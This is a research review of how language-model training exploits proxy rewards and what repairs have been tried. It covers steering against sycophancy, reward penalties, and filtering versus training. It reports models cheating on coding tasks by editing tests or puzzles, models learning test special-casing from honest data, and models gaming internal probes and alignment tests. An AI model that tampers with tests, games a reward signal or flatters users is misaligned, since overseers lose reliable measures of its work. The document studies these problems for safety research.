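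On seven topics, the unsteered model usually agreed with both positions. Its agreement averaged 93%, and steering cut it by 89%. Steering also cut agreement with correct statements of well-established facts, which started at 96%, by 14%. The model almost never agreed with false versions of those facts, with or without steering. Steering therefore made the sycophancy measure much better but factual accuracy slightly worse, and a test using only the false statements would have missed the harm.

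By our test, the direction acts on a general tendency to say yes, which affects both kinds of agreement. Agreement about cats and dogs is easier to shift than agreement about the shape of the Earth. Six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether steering helps when a user has persuaded a model to accept a factual error.

The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied clearly different regions, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that information can be read from activations even when editing them can't change it. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found the same gap, since classifiers could detect sycophancy in several parts of a network but steering worked only through a few attention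 heads in the middle layers.

Other experiments found more selective directions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic direction moderately changed agreement with misinformation and barely changed agreement with true claims. Buchan's direction pooled all kinds of agreement, which may explain the different result. But the unsteered Qwen model correctly agreed with true claims in only 6.2% of its outputs, so steering could not have reduced genuine agreement by much.

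*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested ready-made directions for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, directions for doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy direction did, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. We would want both results from a repair. But some very strong steering degraded a Qwen model's output, and a drop in sycophancy in that case could just mean that the model had stopped working properly.

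*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no direction that worked reliably in the models it tested. It argues that earlier studies lacked a necessary control for overfitting, a risk when researchers compute a direction from few examples.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which steering attention heads made models more truthful while preserving their scores on general benchmarks. Those scores help check for broad damage, but they might not show whether a model has become reluctant to agree with true statements.

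### Supplying or removing a trait during training

Steering a finished model leaves in place the mechanisms that training has strengthened. Developers can instead edit the activations during training, so that training reinforces the unwanted mechanism less.

*Preventative steering*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, does this by temporarily supplying the unwanted trait. It uses a *persona vector*, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can extract such a vector from a plain description of the trait.

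In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method. They had a language model write five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. The model they planned to train then answered the same questions under both instructions in each pair. They averaged the activations over each set of answers, subtracted one average from the other, and took the mean over the five pairs to get the vector v. During fine-tuning, but not afterward, they added 5v to the activations at one layer, at every position in the text.

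To see why this could work, suppose the strength of the trait in an answer is w + s, where w comes from the weights and s from steering. The training answers have a strength of 1. Without steering, training raises w from 0 to 1. If s is already 1, the model fits the data from the start, so training leaves w at 0 and the trait disappears when the steering stops. If s is 0.6, w rises to 0.4.

This argument assumes that the training data has a particular level of the trait for the model to match. Reinforcement learning on an unlimited score has no such level. If the score is 0.6Y + 0.8N, adding a constant to N leaves the gradient unchanged, so training pushes N up just as hard as before. Supplying the trait helps only if the score stops rising once the trait is strong enough, or if the training objective gives less credit for what the steered model already does.

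*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach and removes the unwanted concept during training. The original procedure compares a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and finds the main directions in which they differ. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept. If the columns of Q are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, fine-tuning then runs again with

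h ← h − QQᵀh

at the chosen layers. For example, if h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training can't use the removed component, because the edit also blocks gradients along it. As with preventative steering, developers remove the edit before deployment.

Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine set-ups where the training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. One dataset was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. The researchers then used language models or simple rules to score both traits on other prompts, so they could detect a method that suppressed the unwanted trait by preventing all learning.

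On average, preventative steering offered one of the best trade-offs among existing methods between suppressing unwanted traits and keeping wanted ones, while CAFT and a KL penalty on neutral text did worse. Riché and colleagues' own method trains a small removable set of weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches those weights during the main training run, and then discards them. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted ones. The uncertainty in these results was large. Riché and colleagues also changed how CAFT finds its directions, so its weaker result may not apply to the original procedure.

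The most relevant set-up here is the only one with sycophancy as the unwanted trait. Neither preventative steering nor CAFT suppressed it, and the removable weights suppressed it only partially. The model had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so it is hard to draw conclusions about ordinary assistants.

Both older methods also require a usable representation of the trait. When a model rarely showed a trait on request, Riché and colleagues could get a persona vector only by relaxing the rules for selecting examples. CAFT requires someone to interpret the candidate directions, and choosing the wrong one could remove something useful.

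A trait that has been suppressed on ordinary prompts can still appear on others. In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and drop the request afterwards. Riché and colleagues found that the trait could return when a later prompt resembled the request, even one that negated it, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." Training had made the mechanism depend on the prompt, which a test on ordinary prompts would not reveal.

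### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Developers can also repair the proxy. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, estimate how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept and subtract a multiple of that estimate from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

If s measures N exactly, setting λ to 0.8 turns the score 0.6Y + 0.8N into 0.6Y, which rewards only quality. But if the estimate also picks up some quality, so that s = N + cY, the new score is (0.6 − 0.8c)Y, which favours worse answers when c is greater than 0.75.

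Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and tried to discourage one formatting style at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. Many of these corrections also reduced the other styles. Corrections based on estimates from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations into many narrow features, were more selective but left more of the targeted style in place. The best methods mostly preserved accuracy on a general set of benchmarks.

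Training on Dolci had weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, and subtracting a concept worked well for restoring them. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it increased these refusals more consistently than the alternatives did, without making the models refuse more harmless requests, and it kept much of the accuracy gained from training. Because harmless requests and accuracy were tested separately, this is good evidence that the correction acted on the intended behaviour.

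Steering towards refusal while training on the preferred answers worked less well, and the trained model responded less to the same steering vector afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training compensated for the edit. They got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers. The steering accounted for the refusals in some of those answers, so there was less pressure on the model to weaken refusal in general.

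The results for sycophancy were much weaker. The model was already very sycophantic before DPO, and DPO changed this only slightly. Increasing λ brought sycophancy back to roughly its earlier level, and increasing λ further reduced benchmark accuracy without reducing sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues think the preference data contained too little information about sycophancy for the correction to use.

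### Training pairs that separate length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to stop a response's length from affecting its score by retraining the reward model on pairs that separate length from content. In their causal diagram, content and length together determine the response, and the response determines the score.

They used a language model to write variants of answers. Some variants change only the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition, and others change only the content, for example by replacing useful details.

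When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, Kim and colleagues rewrite A at B's length to get A′. If the reward model prefers B to A′, length probably decided the original comparison. They call a pair length-biased when more than half of such rewrites reverse the preference, and 47% of 49,861 pairs met this definition. They then retrain the reward model to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content.

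The first of these labels comes from the change in the reward model's preference, not from a new human judgement. The reversal shows that the rewrite affected the reward model's preference, but it doesn't establish that B is better. Shortening A might have removed a helpful explanation or tidied its prose. Reber and colleagues use a second rewrite to cancel side effects like these. Kim and colleagues did use a classifier to check that the content had stayed the same.

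The test for length bias used pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 25% of pairs, and the fully retrained one did so in 49%. Random scores would do so in 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose only from 49% to 51%. Retraining therefore seems to have removed a strong bias toward longer answers without making the reward model much better at judging content.

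The policies trained with these reward models differed much more. The table gives their win rates on AlpacaEval against a 7-billion-parameter chat model. ODIN is an earlier reward model design with separate outputs for content and length.

| Reward model used for PPO | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
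| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Retrained on the new pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The retrained reward model's policy won more often even without length control, although its answers were only about half as long. ODIN's policy wrote similarly short answers and did far worse, so brevity alone can't explain the gain. The improvement is still surprising, because the retrained reward model did little better than chance on the general tests. An automatic judge decided the wins, so a human evaluation would be a valuable check.

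### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy from the formula for ideal KL-penalised training. To measure how often the reward favours agreement with a user's mistake, they first generated 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

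To stop this increase, Shapira and colleagues consider only policies that agree with the user's false belief no more often than the base model does. They look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from π\*, the ideal policy without the correction. A(y) is 1 if an answer y agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise.

The divergence from π\* has two parts, one from changing the total share of agreeing answers and one from changing the relative probabilities of answers within the agreeing or the non-agreeing group. Only the first change is needed to meet the limit, so the best solution lowers the agreeing share just enough to do so and keeps the proportions within each group. Subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing answer produces this solution.

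To find λ, let p be the base model's share of agreeing answers. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the rest. Ideal training gives the two groups total weights of p·m₁ and (1 − p)·m₀. The penalty multiplies the first weight by exp(−λ/β). To bring the ratio back to p/(1 − p), this factor must equal m₀/m₁, so

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is 0.

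For example, suppose a base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and half of its agreeing answers and half of its other answers give a detailed explanation. Agreement adds 1 point to the score and detail adds 2. With β = 1, ideal training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40%. Since m₁/m₀ = e, the penalty is 1 point. The penalty keeps agreement at 20%, but training still raises the score by increasing the share of detailed answers from 50% to 88%.

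The penalty only prevents an increase, so the base model's own sycophancy remains. Calculating a different λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe a version with one penalty for all prompts, which limits agreement on average but allows it to rise on some.

The penalty applies only to prompts that express a false belief, so developers need to know which beliefs are false. Applying it to every prompt would also discourage agreement with true statements, much as Buchan's steering direction did. Developers also need a reliable detector of agreement, which is difficult because users often imply their beliefs and a model can endorse them through what it emphasises. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

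They didn't test the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. It is still unknown whether the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty.

### What if other shortcuts remain?

All these repairs target a shortcut that someone has already identified, and training may make the model rely more on another one. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, for instance, penalizing length led to more confident answers.

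Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that later training can also restore a behaviour without reversing the edit that removed it. They built steering permanently into the weights of five models. One edit was meant to stop the models from refusing requests. Supervised fine-tuning then removed 69% of that edit's effect on average, while their RLHF set-up removed 2%. Across the experiments, training reversed 0.4% of the weight changes, so most of the recovery must have come through other changes to the network.

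Blocking one shortcut can still be worthwhile. Suppose N consists of two independent shortcuts that contribute equally to the score, and training can move quality and both shortcuts equally easily. Gradient ascent to an average score of 3.24 gives an average quality of 1.94. If developers freeze one shortcut, average quality at the same score is 2.86, because more of the score has to come from better answers, but reaching that score takes about 47% more training. With the original amount of training, freezing the shortcut lowers the score and leaves average quality at 1.94.

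This assumes the remaining shortcut is harmless. If each unit of it reduced quality by more than about 1.06, freezing the other shortcut would make answers worse at the same score, because training would rely more on the remaining one.

Some of the methods don't require developers to know the model's causal structure in advance. To use Riché and colleagues' removable weights, developers need examples of the unwanted trait but don't have to find the neurons that produce it. Examples from an unrelated dataset worked about as well as examples resembling the main training data. Someone still has to recognise the trait as a problem and collect or generate examples of it.

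Bhalla and colleagues find candidates before training by comparing the sparse autoencoder's features in the preferred and rejected answers. They predict that features more common in the preferred answers will become more common in the model's output. For features in the dataset as a whole, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what DPO changed, and for features tied to particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%. They also correctly predicted that training on Dolci would make the model comply with more unsafe requests.

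With this method, developers can discover a shortcut before training exploits it, at least for concepts that the autoencoder can represent. But the method predicts which features will become more common, not which ones improve answers. A feature such as length or confidence could be a shortcut in one kind of answer and a sign of useful work in another, so developers still need independent measures of quality to decide what to remove.

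## Where does filtering end and training begin?

Developers often filter a model's answers and then train the model on the ones they keep. This combines the two methods that davidad and Jenner contrasted. Whether the score stays linked to quality depends largely on whether, and how often, developers use the selected answers to update the weights.

### Four ways to use the same scores

| Procedure | What the scores affect | What can change in the model |
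|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which finished answer the user sees | Nothing |
| One round of fine-tuning on kept answers | A fixed set of training data | Any weight, with a fixed target |
| Repeated rounds | Data that each updated model writes | Any weight, with a new target each round |
| Policy-gradient training | Every update | Any weight, with new answers after every few steps or every step |

Best-of-n doesn't change any of the model's equations, so answers with a given score are as good as they were before. This holds only if the prompt also stays the same. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could game task specifications by reflecting repeatedly on their attempts within the prompt. No weights changed, but each attempt changed the input to the next. A developer who puts scores into the prompt is therefore doing more than filtering, even though the model's mechanisms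 are intact.

Fine-tuning on kept answers can change any mechanism. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes its objective as

J(π) = Σ μ(y) · R(y) · log π(y), summing over outputs with positive reward

Here μ is the distribution the outputs came from. If μ is the base model and R is 1 for every kept answer, the best possible π is the filtered distribution. A model that fits the data perfectly would produce in one attempt what filtering produces after many, with the same quality at each score.

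This fixed target matters when one mechanism is easier to train than another. In the earlier example, both quality Y and other features N raise the score. Suppose fine-tuning on the best-of-1,000 answers can move the averages of both. If it runs long enough, average quality reaches 1.94, the same as in those answers, even when N is four times as easy to move as Y. In that case, gradient ascent on the score reached an average quality of only 0.67.

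But a fixed target doesn't help a model that can't reach it. If changing the weights can shift only the average score, the average quality of the model's answers stays at 0, as it did with a KL penalty, even though the training answers were excellent.

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, starts out in the same direction as fine-tuning on kept answers. The gradient of the average reward is

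∇E_π[r(y)] = E_π[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

If the reward r is 1 for answers that pass a check and 0 for the rest, the first policy-gradient step has the same direction as the first fine-tuning step on all the answers that pass. The two methods differ after that, because policy-gradient training draws new answers from the updated model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that strict on-policy training needs new data after every step.

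### What repeated rounds can amplify

Repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning fall between filtering outputs alone and training directly on the reward. In one recipe from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the current model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts in every round. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt then produces the model for the next round.

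Suppose a coding model cheats on 1% of its attempts, and cheating always passes the tests. The other 99% are honest and pass half the time. About 2% of the passing answers are then cheats. If the model learns to reproduce the passing answers exactly, all its answers pass, so further rounds of filtering remove nothing and the share of cheats stays at about 2%.

But a model may learn to copy the decision to cheat more easily than it learns to program better. If its honest attempts still pass only half the time, the odds of cheating double with each round. Cheating rises to 24% of attempts after five rounds and 91% after ten. Filtering the original model's answers with the same tests would have left cheats at 2% of the passing answers, however many answers the model generated.

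*CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, restarts each round of fine-tuning from the same base checkpoint to avoid drift. It adds each round's new data to the old. Restarting discards the earlier weight changes, but their effects can persist in the data that later models wrote. In the example, mixing in older answers would slow the increase in cheating without stopping it.

Filtering can also change which problems a model learns from. If a model answers two problems equally often, and solves one 80% of the time and the other 10% of the time, keeping only correct answers leaves, on average, eight times as many for the easier problem. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this bias. In *Aletheia* (2026), models that judge code scored 51.2 when trained on every correct answer and 67.2 when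 trained on at most five per group. Best-of-n avoids this bias because it returns one answer per prompt.

Developers can also filter answers inside the training loop. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined a setting in which the answers the teacher favoured most were less often correct even before training, so training didn't break a useful link between the signal and correctness. Every run that excluded pathological answers from its updates recovered from a collapse, and starting from a cleaner model avoided the collapse altogether.

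### Cheating that passes the filter

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where this kind of amplification is easy to measure. A model receives one file with an arithmetic puzzle and another with a test of its solution. It can solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the puzzle or making the test always pass. Passing the test is the proxy reward, and the researchers can check exactly whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

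OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) passed by cheating, and a filter that keeps whatever passes the test can't remove such answers.

As a control, the researchers trained eight other models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on the filtered solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating was close to zero after fine-tuning, but in several models it rose within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token. But Llama 3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

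In a second control, the cheats were removed from the data before Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on it. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The difference therefore came from the few cheats in the data, not from fine-tuning in general. Identifying those cheats required an exact check of true quality, but the check only had to be run once, on a fixed set of answers.

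Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples for three smaller models while keeping the dataset at 2,000 examples. Cheating started later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. All three versions of Llama 3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time, so the share mainly affected how quickly the behaviour spread.

The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats before either stage of training, compared with 38% after both. A language model identified the cheats, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

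Just after fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated on the original puzzles. A low rate at that point is a poor predictor of cheating after further training, because even a rare behaviour can spread if it reliably earns reward.

### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

Removing every bad answer doesn't always solve the problem. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems with tests in the prompt, including one incorrect test. A solution counted as a hack if it contained a special case to pass a test. With instructions to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, 28% of the model's answers were hacks.

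The researchers then drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and discarded any remaining hacks. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked many by hand, removing two or three hacks that the model had missed. This left 146 examples.

Two copies of GPT-4o-mini were trained on the same examples, except that only one copy's prompts included the original instruction. On new problems from the same source, that copy hacked less than the original model, while the copy trained without the instruction hacked significantly more.

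This is probably because the examples included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. The model learned to reason this way without being told to, even though every training example ended in honest code.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose that, without the instruction, a model reasons about passing tests 10% of the time, and half of that reasoning leads to a hack, so its hack rate is 5%. With the instruction, it reasons this way 56% of the time, so its hack rate is 28%. About 39% of the honest answers (28 of every 72) then contain this reasoning. If training on those answers without the instruction teaches the model to reason this way 39% of the time, and half of that reasoning still leads to a hack, its hack rate rises from 5% to 19%. For training to reduce hacking,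 it would have to lower the chance that such reasoning leads to a hack from 50% to below about 13%.

The same assumptions explain why training with the instruction helps. When the instruction is present, reasoning about tests falls from 56% to 39%, and the hack rate falls from 28% to 19%.

They also fit the results of training other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Training without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For every model, though, training without the instruction produced more hacking than training with it. The effect therefore probably didn't come only from *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, usually when both share a base model.

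In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, fine-tuning on filtered answers increased hacking when the model had written those answers in response to a different prompt from the one used in training. When the prompts matched, fine-tuning reduced hacking, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model on its own filtered answers generally makes it worse. One commenter on the paper noted that filtering also creates a difference between training and testing, since the training examples contain no hacks but the model can still produce them later.

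Alex Turner, who mentored the project, took the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Another commenter separated two versions of this claim. The first is that training on an answer makes the reasoning written in it more likely, which is clearly true. The second is that training also strengthens the hidden computation that originally produced the text. This might happen, but gradient descent tends to make whichever change most easily raises the text's probability, and that could strengthen a different computation. The experiment supports the first claim more directly than the second, and Jenner's argument is closer to the second. The researchers agreed that training on the code without the reasoning would have been a useful control.

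The researchers confirmed the effect only in this setting and in a multiple-choice version of it. They also thought changing the prompt in this way was almost certainly not why frontier models hack rewards today.

### Selecting whole models

In 2025, Matt MacDermott extended the distinction between training and filtering from answers to whole models. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an AI system, and 10% of the resulting models are *aligned*, meaning that they have the goals the developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Developers train a model using a random idea, discard it if it fails the test, and repeat until one passes. By Bayes' rule,

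P(aligned | passes) = (0.1 · 0.9) / (0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 50%

This figure is calculated from the assumptions. Only 18% of models pass, so developers would need between five and six full training runs on average.

Alternatively, they could penalise failing the test during training. MacDermott expects that only about 10% of the models that pass would then be aligned. This figure is a conjecture based on his assumption that every misaligned model that fails the test has similar weights to a misaligned model that passes. Training could then make a failing model pass by changing its weights slightly, while leaving it misaligned.

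MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Someone who asks strangers in the street will probably find a French speaker, but someone who first puts up a poster offering a large prize for the translation will mostly find people who looked it up.

Selection helps much less if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, just 2% of the models that pass are aligned. MacDermott accepts this, and suggests that several independent tests could together be as effective as one good test. If models had to pass three such tests, about 7.5% of those that passed would be aligned.

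The calculation also treats each candidate as an independent draw. One commenter objected that alignment may turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the first failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. If the test's errors are independent, developers who keep trying will eventually get a pass in either case. The model they accept then has a 10% chance overall of being aligned, the same as without filtering.

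Developers also don't usually choose their next idea at random. They look at which models did well on the test and try something similar, so the results influence the next model's weights through the developers' decisions. MacDermott acknowledges this, but expects this process to exploit the test's errors much less than gradient descent would. That seems reasonable for a handful of runs, but less so as the search gets longer and more automated.

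A published reply argues that we can't rank the two approaches in general. Bayes' rule for a given way of training is

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test · P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training against the test can make the test less informative but also make aligned models more common. Suppose 10% of models are aligned before training, and 50% of those that pass the filter are aligned. If training made every model pass, it would do better than filtering if it raised the aligned share to 60%, but worse if it raised the share only to 30%.

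According to the reply, many proxies for alignment are also already part of an ordinary training objective, so developers' usual training already pushes models to satisfy them. Some proxies might do more good early in training, before a model can pass the test dishonestly. If developers have a good test and enough spare runs, the reply recommends learning which training ideas fail and abandoning them, instead of only discarding individual models.

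The reply is right that MacDermott's conclusion doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone. But developers who train against their best test may no longer be able to tell whether the training worked. In the example where every model passes, they would see the same result whether the share of aligned models had risen to 60% or stayed at 10%. To tell the difference, they would need another test that wasn't used in training.

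### Rewarding a signal inside the model

The test could be a probe that reads a model's activations. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small, unreviewed Stanford course project, used the same probe both to select answers and to train a model. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to write an equation that combines a few numbers to reach a target. The probe used the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. On held-out problems, the probe gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one about 98% of the time.

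The probe worked well as a selector. Choosing the answer it scored highest among 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The gain was 8.6 percentage points in a version of the model with three times as many parameters.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using the probe score as the only reward. They did two runs, one starting from a model already trained on correct answers and the other from an earlier fine-tuned version.

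| Starting model | Average probe score | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on correct answers | 0.45 → 0.99 | 57% → 32% |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.47 → 0.99 | 30% → 17% |

In the first run, accuracy stayed roughly level for about 30 steps before the probe score and accuracy diverged. In a separate test of the first answer in each response, accuracy fell further, from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second.

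These results show that a score can rise while quality falls, and also that training can make a high score a weaker sign of a correct answer. As a selector that accepted only scores above 0.86, the probe accepted an answer on about half of the problems, and 98% of the accepted answers were correct. After the first training run, the average score was 0.99, but only a third of the answers were correct. Filtering can't cause such a large drop in quality at a given score. The comparison isn't perfect, because the selector probably accepted answers to easier problems, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

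The trained model learned to imitate the style of good reasoning. In the model trained on correct answers, responses with more stock phrases such as "step by step" were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). After the second probe-reward run, every response had at least three kinds of these phrases, and the correlation was 0.03. Part of that drop could be due to the lack of variation in style, but the low accuracy confirms that the style no longer indicated correct answers.

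An internal reading has another weakness as a reward. If a separate, frozen model scores the text, training can raise the score only by changing the text. But if the reward comes from the activations of the model in training, a weight update could raise it by changing those activations directly, without improving the answer or even changing it. Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly updated the model that supplied the activations to the newest version, so training could raise the reward in either way. Taking the activations from a frozen copy of the original model would have shown how much of the failure came from each.

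They also tried two versions that gave the probe less influence. In the first, the reward was the probe score multiplied by the result of an exact check, so a wrong answer could never earn more than 0.1. In the second, they kept the four of eight responses that the probe scored highest and used the exact check as the reward. Neither collapsed. First-answer accuracy was 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points higher, respectively, than with ordinary training, but neither gain was significant when the researchers counted only one response per problem.

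A third design uses the probe as a *baseline*, which is an estimate of the expected reward that training subtracts to reduce noise. For each response i in a group of G, the training signal is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other responses' probe scores) / (G − 1)

The exact check supplies rᵢ. The subtracted term doesn't depend on response i, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the model gains nothing on average by raising its probe score. Yeung and Ramaswamy gave theoretical support for this design but did not compare it experimentally with ordinary training.

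They conclude that results improve as the policy gets less access to the probe. But all three of these designs also kept an exact check of true quality in the reward, while the failed runs did not. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of limiting access to the probe from the effect of keeping the check. None of the three designs could be used in this form on tasks with no exact check, which is where developers would most want to use a probe.

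The same concern applies to external monitors, since Khalifa and colleagues cite evidence that optimisation pressure can make misbehaviour harder to detect.

Internal readings can still be useful in a reward. Bhalla and colleagues used them to restore refusals of harmful requests. They trained with DPO on a fixed set of answers, so training didn't repeatedly score new answers from the updated model. That may have given the model fewer chances to exploit errors in the estimates, though it could still have learned from any errors in the original answers' scores.
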